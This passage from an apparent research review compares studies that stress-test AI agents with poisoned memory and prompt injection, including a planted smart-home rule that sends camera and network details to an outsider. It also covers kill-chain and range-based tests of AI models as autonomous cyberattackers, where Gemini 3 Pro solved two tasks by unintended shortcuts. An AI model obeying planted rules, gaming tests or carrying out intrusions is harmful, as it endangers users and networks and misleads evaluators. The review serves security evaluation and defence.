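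The team also used the probes to help test a fix, a rule added to the final step against including links or text unrelated to the topic. In the scenarios the rule addressed, the average score in the final report fell by about half, but at least one attack in each scenario still succeeded completely. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so the average understates the remaining risk.

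These scores measure how strongly the attacker's text affected the report, so a score of 0.17 doesn't mean that 17 per cent of attacks worked. An AI model assigned many of the scores, and its scores exactly matched human labels for 76.8 per cent of a sample of 99 reports. AI-Q's tools can only search, so the tests could not show whether an agent would send an email or make a payment. The probes follow the steps of AI-Q's software rather than the stages of NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain, which is a conceptual model.

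### Larger tests of poisoned memory

No published study appears to have repeated Wang's experiment, but several from 2026 score attacks on an agent's memory by stage. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In the first session, the agent meets a malicious rule during ordinary work and may save it. In the second, a user makes a harmless request that gives the agent a reason to recall the rule.

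The table gives the average results. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows roughly what share of the attacks that reached each checkpoint passed it.

| Checkpoint | Share of all cases | Share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | 91% |
| The memory contains the malicious rule | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent recalls the rule later | 76.1% | 90% |
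| The agent adopts the rule | 53.7% | 71% |
| The harmful result follows | 50.3% | 94% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, more attacks failed at adoption than at any other checkpoint, whereas the memory write was decisive in Wang's two-agent test. This may be partly because Wang used open commands, while Chen and colleagues disguised theirs as workplace rules, such as a temporary payment procedure that the agent might save without its expiry date. They also tested no Claude models, which had stopped the most attacks in Wang's study.

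The larger sample gives stronger evidence for the pattern in the GPT-5-mini example. When the personal agent OpenClaw used its built-in memory, attacks succeeded at similar overall rates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59 per cent) and GPT-5.5 (57 per cent). DeepSeek stored the malicious rule in 298 of 310 cases, and 183 of those attacks (61 per cent) succeeded. GPT-5.5 stored it in only 240 cases, but 177 of those attacks (74 per cent) succeeded. GPT-5.5 kept the rule out of memory more often, but it was worse at resisting the rule once it was stored.

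In one smart-home case, an attacker plants a rule telling the agent to share device status, lock and camera information, and an outline of the home network with an after-sales group, without asking again. The homeowner later requests a maintenance summary. In the four set-ups that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the agent sent the information to a simulated outside service.

The benchmark also tests repair, which resembles PETIoT's fixing stage. When a user asked for a clean-up, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious rule in 86.3 per cent of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1 per cent they did so and kept all the legitimate memories they needed. A low attack success rate didn't guarantee a good repair. When OpenClaw with DeepSeek switched to a memory system called A-MEM, the attack success rate barely changed, but successful repairs rose from 46.3 to 87.6 per cent.

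An AI judge decided most of the checkpoints and agreed with two human annotators about 91 per cent of the time. Small gaps between neighbouring stages may therefore reflect judging errors. The drop at adoption is larger, so judging errors are less likely to explain it.

### Testing the later stages separately

When a model blocks most attacks early, few cases remain for studying the later stages. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Memory* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the malicious memories meant to influence an agent's actions. They therefore tested the later stages separately, giving each of six models a similar number of planted memories.

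They compared a simple published attack on the memory write with one that an AI system had refined over repeated attempts. Sonnet 4.6 stored nothing from the simple attack. It stored 64.2 per cent of the refined attack's false preferences and beliefs, but only 6.5 per cent of the memories intended to steer actions. GPT-5.5 stored 4.2 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs from the simple attack and 99.8 per cent from the refined one. Wang's plain injections may therefore have made Claude's memory write look safer than it would be against a determined attacker, although the models and tasks differed.

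The later results support Wang's suggestion that Claude is more careful when writing to memory than when reading from it. When a planted memory was relevant to a new task and the system retrieved it, Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60 per cent of the agent tests, compared with 79 to 89 per cent for the other five models. Sonnet was the most resistant model at both stages, but its advantage was much smaller once the memory was in place.

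Testing stages separately makes it harder to estimate the risk of a whole attack. Multiplying Sonnet's rates for writing (6.5 per cent), retrieval in relevant tasks (94 per cent) and use (60 per cent) gives an overall success rate of about 4 per cent. This assumes that the few memories the model accepts are as easy to retrieve and follow as the ones planted for the later tests. Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the stages in a separate analysis and found overall success rates of 3 to 66 per cent across the models for relevant agent tasks.

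### When the same rate measures different things

Even studies that divide attacks into stages define similar terms differently. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the "attack success rate" is how often the malicious instruction enters memory. A separate rate measures how often a stored instruction influences a later session. Chen and colleagues use a similar name for the share of attacks that go all the way to a harmful result, so a rate of 80 per cent would be much worse under their definition.

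Definitions of "persistence" vary as well. Wang counts a marker as persisting as soon as the first agent writes it down, even if the second agent reads it moments later. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures how many poisoned memories are still active after a dormant period, which is closer to an intruder's lasting hold on a computer. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes whether the original memory survives from whether it spreads into new ones, since an agent that acts on a malicious instruction may create another copy by recording what it did. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) also scores persistence in stages, but its agents are the attackers.

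Classifying failed attacks can be just as useful. *MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes attacks that never entered memory, those that the agent stored but did not retrieve, and those that it retrieved without effect on its behaviour. In the second group, the malicious instruction is still in memory and could cause harm if another question causes the agent to retrieve it.

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent ran 14,560 tests on an agent framework, and their results show how a single rate can mislead even in a large study. By their rule-based scoring, 5.6 per cent of attacks succeeded fully and 2.0 per cent partly. In another 21.6 per cent, the malicious text reached the model without any recorded effect. An AI judge found almost the same rate of full success, 5.3 per cent, but rated 7.3 per cent as partial, so the rate of partial success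 depended much more on the scoring method than the rate of full success did.

That 5.3 per cent also combines two kinds of attack. Three of the 35 goals required the agent only to produce certain text, and 35.7 per cent of those attacks succeeded. The other 32 required an action, such as sending an email or transferring money, and only 2.5 per cent succeeded. The three text goals account for more than half of the successes. Ying and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately.

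*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracks attacks through observable events on simulated websites. For attacks planted in web pages, it records whether the agent clicks the first malicious link or button and whether the harmful change remains at the end. It also checks whether the agent made the change and then undid it. Clicks and saved changes are easier to verify than whether a model has adopted an idea, but they reveal less about why an attack stopped.

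### The stages that these experiments do not measure

Together, these studies cover three of Lockheed Martin's seven stages reasonably well: exploitation (the agent adopts the instruction), installation (it keeps the instruction in memory) and actions on objectives (the harmful tool call). Wang's relay between agents and the spread that *MAPLE-Guard* measures are limited forms of lateral movement.

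None of the experiments scores weaponization or reconnaissance, whether by the attacker or by a compromised model. Pulipaka and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used AI to improve their attacks over many attempts, but they measured how well the attacks worked and did not score the preparation as a stage. Command and control is also missing, because no test has an attacker send new orders to an already compromised agent.

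Delivery is the omission that most affects how to read the results. The testers place the malicious text where the agent will find it, whereas a real email might go to a spam folder and a real document might never appear in a search. Chen and colleagues say their benchmark measures risk only after the attacker's content has entered the agent's work. If one malicious document in ten got that far, their average success rate of 50.3 per cent would mean that about 5 per cent of the documents an attacker sent succeeded.

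## Experiments that sort hacking tasks by kill chain stage

When the agent is the attacker, a tester can set it a separate exercise for each stage of an intrusion and see how it handles the later stages even if it fails the early ones. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) designed tests of this kind at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They kept all seven of Lockheed Martin's stages under their original names, unlike any of the four chains for attacks on agents.

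Rodriguez and colleagues objected that defenders couldn't use the results of earlier tests. If a model scores well at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), a company still doesn't know whether to change its software, its response plans or nothing. They therefore used the stages to ask where AI would make attacks cheaper, so that defenders could strengthen those points first. This is close to the kill chain's purpose in 2011, although the evidence now comes from testing an AI attacker.

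### What each stage costs an attacker

The framework starts with a collection of representative attacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues combined these with records of other incidents and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until nobody can use it) and attacks on flaws that no vendor has patched. They compare the collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. As AI improves, an evaluator can reassess the same attacks and see which stages now take fewer resources.

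Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers face the greatest difficulty. The researchers could not work out costs from the 12,000 attempts, so they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Target breach. The experts estimated how many days of labour each stage would take a Google specialist of average skill working without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources.

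| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

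At that salary, weaponization takes about five months of one person's time and installation takes about six days. The shares are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, because four of them are below the 10 per cent threshold and all seven add up to about 100. The paper, however, describes them as averages over only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck.

The high cost of actions on objectives comes almost entirely from one case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Without it, the average falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The ranking of weaponization and reconnaissance seems more reliable because each was a bottleneck in at least seven attacks. But all thirteen attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact, and ordinary criminals may have quite different costs. The attackers that British and American agencies described in autumn 2026 relied on known weaknesses and freely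 available frameworks, so weaponization may have cost them very little.

The last two parts of the framework are tests aimed at the bottlenecks and an estimate of how much AI reduces the time, money and skill each stage requires. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in these requirements for stages that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for less skilled attackers. For example, an expert can take months to find an unpatched flaw.

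This argument covers two effects that need different measurements. The first is that attacks become cheaper for people who could already carry them out. On the survey's figures, halving the cost of weaponization would make an average attack about 18 per cent cheaper, while making installation free would save only about 3 per cent. The second is that people who could not attack before become able to. A thief who can't write malware is stuck at weaponization whatever the other stages cost, so an AI model that does only that stage could make the whole attack possible. A survey about a skilled Google employee can be used to estimate the saving, but not to find where a novice would get stuck.

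### Fifty tasks for an early 2025 model

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag tasks from Pattern Labs, a company that had kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The model had 30 interactions for each task and could run one shell command per interaction. A task counted as solved if the hidden string appeared in a command, its result or the model's answer.

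Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved both tasks that only checked whether it could follow instructions, 4 of 8 easy tasks, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or used options that didn't exist, and on harder tasks it kept trying small variations of a standard approach. The paper's introduction gives a different total of 12 solved tasks, 6 of them easy and none hard. Rodriguez and colleagues ran the model with two sets of supporting software, which may explain the difference, but they don't reconcile the figures.

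They also report success by skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Number of tasks that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The last column is an inference. A rate of 6.25 per cent is exactly one in 16, and 11.11 per cent is one in nine. With 6 of 15 and 3 of 10, these add up to 11 solved tasks out of 50, which matches the total. If the groups were this small, one more success would have doubled the rate for exploitation or reconnaissance. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 28 per cent for exploitation and from about 20 to 64 per cent for operational security.

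A group with more easy tasks would also score higher, whatever skill it tested. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those tasks required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the difference is due more to the format of the tasks than to the stage of the attack.

They nevertheless conclude that evaluators have underestimated AI's potential to help with evasion and persistence. They connect the high operational security score mainly to installation and to command and control. In their own survey, those two stages account for the smallest average shares of the cost, and an AI model that did both perfectly would save an attacker less than 10 per cent of the average cost.

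The conclusion about evasion may still be right. Evasion was the most common tactic in the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, and a survey that estimates the cost of each of seven stages has no separate entry for evasion, which can add costs at every stage.

Estimating savings from a success rate is difficult in any case. Solving 40 per cent of evasion tasks doesn't make evasion 40 per cent cheaper. The saving depends on whether the solved tasks are the ones that take people longest, and on the consequences of a failed attempt, which may be a few cents of wasted computing or the discovery of the whole operation.

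### What the stage labels contain

Rodriguez and colleagues report experts' cost estimates for seven kill chain stages but the model's success rates for only four skills. Delivery and actions on objectives have no success rates of their own, so a defender can't look up how well the model did at every stage. Another of the paper's tables merges delivery with exploitation.

The paper also sorts representative techniques from the tasks into seven columns, one for each stage, and several placements are surprising. The weaponization column includes "exploit public-facing application", which means attacking a server that anyone on the internet can reach. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue treats this as initial access, and in the 2011 model the intruder finishes weaponization before touching the target. Logging in with genuine credentials requires no weapon, but the same column includes it as "valid accounts".

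Other entries appear at the wrong point in the attack sequence. Gaining higher privileges through a software flaw is listed under delivery, although an intruder normally does this after getting in. "Exploitation of remote services" is listed under installation, whereas ATT&CK lists it under lateral movement. The seven-stage model has no column for lateral movement, so the technique had to be placed under another stage.

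These choices matter because the columns are meant to show gaps in coverage. None of the four entries under weaponization clearly involves building an attack tool, though the number of entries makes the stage look well covered. The evaluation did include malware development tasks, so the tests may cover this work even though the table doesn't show it. Even so, a reader who relied on the table would misjudge what the tests covered at the most expensive stage.

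The delivery column also has a gap, because none of its four techniques involves persuading a person to open anything. Phishing is one of the seven representative attacks, and Lockheed Martin's original example of delivery was an email attachment. Capture-the-flag tasks are poorly suited to testing this skill because they take place on computers with no employee to deceive.

### Later Gemini models on the same tasks

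The 2025 scores are now a historical baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives newer results for the 12 hard tasks from the same set. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, compared with at most 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The test conditions had also changed. The newer agent could search the web and had between 10 and 200 attempts at each task, only one of which had to succeed. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's 11 solutions used shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts counted both tasks as solved because they judged that the agent could probably have solved them properly. Counting them is reasonable when estimating general ability, but a shortcut may bypass the skill that a task is supposed to represent.

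Google DeepMind also changed its task categories to reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, so exploitation is no longer a category. It still uses the seven Lockheed Martin stages to estimate the cost of attacks. Experts estimate what each stage of past attacks cost and judge how much of the work AI could automate.

By the end of 2025 the tasks had become too easy to track further progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro but gives no count of tasks. Like its predecessor, the model passed the company's alert threshold, which signals that a dangerous level of ability may be near, but did not reach that level. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes a model released in October 2026 as state of the art in cybersecurity and long tasks.

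### Whether solving separate tasks means an agent can join them

Google DeepMind had expected the hard tasks to become inadequate, and it worked with the same outside company on 13 new ones. Each simulates an attack from beginning to end. An agent might have to explore a system, exploit a flaw, map the network behind that system and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard separate tasks but none of the 13 new ones.

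Success on separate tasks therefore did not show that this model could combine them. The way the separate tasks were scored may partly explain this. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts on average. Over 200 attempts, it has about a 98 per cent chance of solving the task at least once, and the task counts as solved. If an attack consisted of four such tasks and the agent had one try at each, it would complete all four about once in six million attempts. An agent that could retry each task would do far better, provided its failures didn't alert anyone.

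A whole attack also requires work that no single task contains. The agent has to recognise that a password it found earlier opens a system it discovered later, and give up on routes that lead nowhere. In a separate exercise, the tester has already chosen the target and supplied whatever the agent needs to begin. The security company Irregular makes this criticism of existing benchmarks in *CyScenarioBench*, arguing that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and how their parts depend on each other.

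The comparison between the two sets of tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length, however. The new tasks were longer, but they were also harder and more realistic, and they covered all seven types of attack, which the first set did not. Gemini 3 Pro might have failed some of the parts even if it had attempted them separately. A score of 0 out of 13 also doesn't show whether the agent failed at the first obstacle or nearly finished.

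People can link the steps of an attack themselves and use AI for individual steps. The American research institute RAND tested whether this helped. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half the participants had access to AI tools, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. On three attack chains that participants had to complete from beginning to end, AI generally gave no statistically significant benefit at any skill level.

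That result did not last either. In a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with the earlier human participants. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. This supports the part of the cost argument about people who previously could not attack at all. It also suggests that the barrier fell when agents began to join the steps of an attack, although the models had also improved in the meantime.

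### Tests organised by ATT&CK

MITRE published a framework for testing AI attackers a month before Google DeepMind's. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) organises tests by the tactics and techniques of ATT&CK instead of the kill chain's seven stages. Like Google DeepMind, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues are dissatisfied with capture-the-flag exercises, which they criticise as all-or-nothing tests with little connection to real threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the project began in spring 2024 and aims to measure both language models and autonomous agents.

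OCCULT is a method for building tests, and Kouremetis and colleagues demonstrated it with three very different benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about what attackers do, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90 per cent of its challenging questions correctly. Kouremetis and colleagues also had language models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated network, where the Llama and Mixtral families performed markedly better than earlier models. Rodriguez and colleagues mention only the multiple-choice questions when they discuss OCCULT, which makes it sound narrower than it is.

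A model that picks the right description of lateral movement from a list knows what the technique is, but only a test such as moving between two simulated machines shows that it can carry the technique out. A chart that marks lateral movement as tested would not distinguish between these results. The same problem would arise with kill chain stages, so an evaluator needs to record the type of test as well as the stage.

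ATT&CK is better at revealing gaps within a stage. In the table by Rodriguez and colleagues, a single entry can make a column look covered. If an evaluator sorted the same entries by ATT&CK, most of the weaponization entries would move to other tactics, and the absence of phishing would be obvious because ATT&CK lists it separately. Lateral movement and evasion would also have their own categories.

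A designer can also begin with a technique and build a task to match. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) includes a task based on one ATT&CK technique for lateral movement, in which the agent takes over an existing remote session. Choosing the label first avoids some of the guesswork of labelling a finished task.

Labelling existing tasks shows how uneven their coverage can be. *CRAKEN* (2025) sorts the exercises in NYU CTF Bench, a public hacking collection, using an earlier paper's mapping to ATT&CK. Thirty-six exercises involve exploiting flaws in programs that run on a user's machine, 17 involve attacking a public-facing application and 9 involve weakening encryption. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the CRAKEN agent solved 6 of the 36 exercises on users' programs (17 per cent) and 5 of the 16 involving poorly protected passwords and keys (31 per cent). A single score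 for the whole collection would depend heavily on how many exercises of each type its designers included.

But ATT&CK does not show which gaps are worth filling. It lists hundreds of techniques, and counting them treats them all as equally important. The seven stages are crude, but few enough that ten experts could put a price on each. An evaluator adding tests could use those prices to decide that preparing attack tools deserved more attention than installation, and then use ATT&CK to choose which techniques to include.

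## Simulated attacks scored by the steps an agent completes

Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 out of 13 on Google DeepMind's end-to-end attacks, but that score doesn't show how close it came to completing any of them. A cyber range can measure partial progress if its designers list the steps of an attack in advance and count how many the agent completes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used this method on models released since August 2024.

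### Two attacks in a fixed order

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, March 2026) introduced two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment).

In both ranges the steps form a single chain. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts arrange the computers, services and flaws in a sequence that begins once the attacker has network access. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, which is also the furthest step it reaches because the order is fixed. AISI averages this score over several runs and plots it against the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model has processed. It also marks named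 milestones that divide the 32 steps into groups.

AISI's posts do not tie these groups to Lockheed Martin's seven stages. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes The Last Ones as "modelled on an enterprise kill chain", which is loosely right, since the range runs in order from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. But the agent starts with access to that network, so completing the range involves only the later part of an intrusion, with no equivalent of the thief's email or the form that the accountant opens. The 2011 model also puts movement between computers in its last stage, "actions on objectives", which would therefore have to include many of the 32 steps.

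### From 1.7 steps to the whole attack

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens produced up to 59 per cent more steps, and the gains did not level off within that range. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, about six for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with that model at about $85, so an attacker without much skill could get further just by spending more.

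In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of the corporate range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered GPT-5.5's first result, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new figures for both models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The table shows results on the corporate range with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

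| Published | Model | Average steps out of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

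With only ten runs per model, small differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 completions out of 10 is about 11 to 60 per cent, which overlaps with the interval of about 31 to 83 per cent for 6 out of 10. The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. In March the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs in May.

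### Why 69 per cent of the steps was 43 per cent of the work

The best run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps, or 69 per cent. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent. On average, the completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. Scoring every step equally therefore makes the agent look closer to finishing the attack than it was.

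In April, AISI raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours without explaining why. If the 22 steps still took 6 hours, the best run covered only 30 per cent of the work. If the estimate for every step rose in the same proportion, the share would remain 43 per cent. Measuring progress in expert hours is therefore fairer than counting steps, but the result is much less certain.

They also measure difficulty for people. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while other tasks that people find hard are easy for models. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. It then stalled, which its speed over the early steps did not predict.

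An average can also obscure differences between runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 in every run would have the same average but would never take over the network.

The problem of unequal steps also arises within a single kill chain stage. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives credit for milestones on the way to a working exploit for part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, but it did not reach the most serious milestone, running any code the attacker chooses, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that milestone in 20 tasks on average. A company deciding how urgently to patch its browsers would learn more from Kimi K3's failure to reach that milestone than from its overall score.

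### When an early step blocks the later ones

When the steps must be completed in order, an agent that fails early has no chance to show what it could do later. Suppose one agent completes four steps and fails at the fifth in nine runs out of ten, but completes all 32 steps in the other run. It would average 6.8 steps. Another agent that always completes exactly seven steps would average 7. The scores are almost equal, although only the first agent can take over the network.

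This happened on Cooling Tower in April. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range with ordinary computers. The seven-step score therefore gave little evidence about the skill the range was built to test. AISI adds that progress curves cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the technical skill for a particular step or loses track of a long plan.

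*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by splitting the attack into two sets of tasks, so an agent that cannot break into a website can still try to move through a network. The first set covers breaking in through websites, with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The second covers what an attacker does after gaining a foothold, with eight simulated company networks and 156 internal computers.

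GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1 per cent of the website tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. If the testers had joined the two sets into one chain, they could not have measured what an agent could do inside the network whenever it failed at the website. The two rates are hard to compare directly because the tasks differ so much. A real attacker needs only one way in, so a low rate across 110 flaws does not mean that the agent would usually fail to get in.

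Liu and colleagues also vary how much help the agent receives. At the lowest level, it gets only the address of a website. At higher levels, it is also told which pages have flaws, and then what type of flaw each one has. In the network tasks, the hints are a map and then details of known flaws. A hint replaces the result of an earlier step, so the tester can examine a later skill even if the agent would not have got that far. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rates rose to 33.0 per cent for websites and 46.3 per cent for networks. Finding and recognising the flaws was evidently part of its difficulty with websites, although it still failed two-thirds of those tasks with help.

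Some of the agents' discoveries were not on the testers' list, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program. A score based on expected flaws leaves out such discoveries. The size of the list can also mislead. Liu and colleagues compare their benchmark's size of 266 with 32 for The Last Ones, but the 266 appears to be the sum of 110 flaws and 156 computers, while the 32 is a number of steps.

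Splitting an attack has the same drawback as testing separate tasks, because an agent that can do both halves may still fail to connect them. The drawback is smaller here than in a set of short exercises, because each network task still requires the agent to link several actions across different computers.

### Attack trees

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, uses attack trees instead. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the different ways of reaching it. At the accounting firm, the goal is to steal the tax records. One branch might use a malicious form and another a stolen password. Each point in the tree can have preconditions. For example, the thief must find an account with access to the records before opening them.

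Irregular builds the trees from real incidents, noting the attackers' decisions and the conditions they faced. It then creates new simulated networks so that a model cannot rely on a remembered solution. It tests agents at three levels: a single task, a path along one branch, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. Some scenarios include simulated employees with different levels of security awareness, so these tests can cover deception, which capture-the-flag tasks leave out.

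The benchmark also records how an agent fails, for example by choosing the wrong branch, pursuing a dead end or assuming something about the network that is no longer true. These records could help explain why models stall, which AISI is uncertain about. An agent that lacks a skill should fail on every branch that needs it, while one that plans badly may fail on a branch even though it can do each task involved. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of gradual errors over long runs are still coarse.

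When the steps form a line, every agent attempts the same ones, so a score of 17 represents much the same progress for two models released a year apart. In a tree, two agents may reach the same depth by doing different work, and an evaluator has to decide whether exploring three dead ends counts as progress. Irregular lists design complexity as a drawback of whole campaigns. It also keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from learning the answers but makes it harder for outsiders to check the branches.

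A tree is better when an attack has several realistic routes. If an agent finds an exposed password and skips half the expected work, an evaluator using a tree can credit the route it took, rather than marking the skipped steps as missing or counting them as completed, as a line would require. But a tree has no loops, so it can't directly show an intruder repeatedly mapping a network and moving. The designer has to draw each new round as another branch and decide in advance how many to allow.

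### Giving each step its own difficulty

Irregular also has a method for handling unequal steps, described in *Introducing SOLVE+*. It scores six capabilities: finding flaws, developing exploits, reconnaissance, operational security (avoiding detection), social engineering, and planning. Test designers score each step before any agent attempts it, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10 based on how hard it would be for a person.

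The five capabilities other than planning combine into a score for each step. If c₁ to c₅ are their scores, the formula is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Because e is about 2.72, each extra point multiplies a capability's weight by nearly three. Subtracting 4 ensures that a step requiring only one capability keeps that capability's score. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets a combined score of 3.2, because the harder part has much more weight. A similar formula combines the step scores into a score for the whole scenario, and the planning score, divided by five, is then added.

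Irregular demonstrates the system on MITRE's ten-step imitation of APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, lateral movement, scores 3.4, while a later data collection step scores only 0.8. Taken literally, the scale makes lateral movement about 13 times as hard as that later step, although a simple count of completed steps would give each one point. The whole scenario scores 5.4, with a planning score of 4.2. The formula implies that lateral movement and one other step, which scores 3.0, account for about half the combined difficulty of all ten steps.

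Doubling the number of equally hard steps adds at most 0.7 of a point before planning is taken into account, so a long attack gets little credit for its length alone. Irregular therefore recommends publishing the score for each step as well as the total, which describes only the test and does not measure an agent.

Irregular reviewed the cyber kill chain and ATT&CK while designing SOLVE+, but organized its scores by capability rather than by attack stage. Reconnaissance is the only stage whose name it kept. SOLVE+ has no separate score for developing malware, which Irregular considers a mix of ordinary programming and skills the system already covers. An evaluator using only SOLVE+ would therefore have no single score for weaponization, the stage with the largest average share of the cost in Google DeepMind's survey.

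Scores for each capability can still show differences that a count of steps would miss. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved every individual network attack task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94 per cent. It also solved a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had managed. On evasion tasks, however, the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. A model can therefore get further through an attack without getting much better at hiding it.

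SOLVE+ is at version 0.5, and Irregular accepts that the scale is subjective. Irregular gives scorers written descriptions of each level and has colleagues review the scores. The scale also shares a weakness with expert hours, because both are based on human difficulty and a step that takes a person great effort may be easy for an agent.

### A network with no planned route

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers did not plant a route to the goal, so there was no list of intended steps to count.

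AISI reported whether each run succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These yes-or-no results cannot distinguish the two successful models or show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got.

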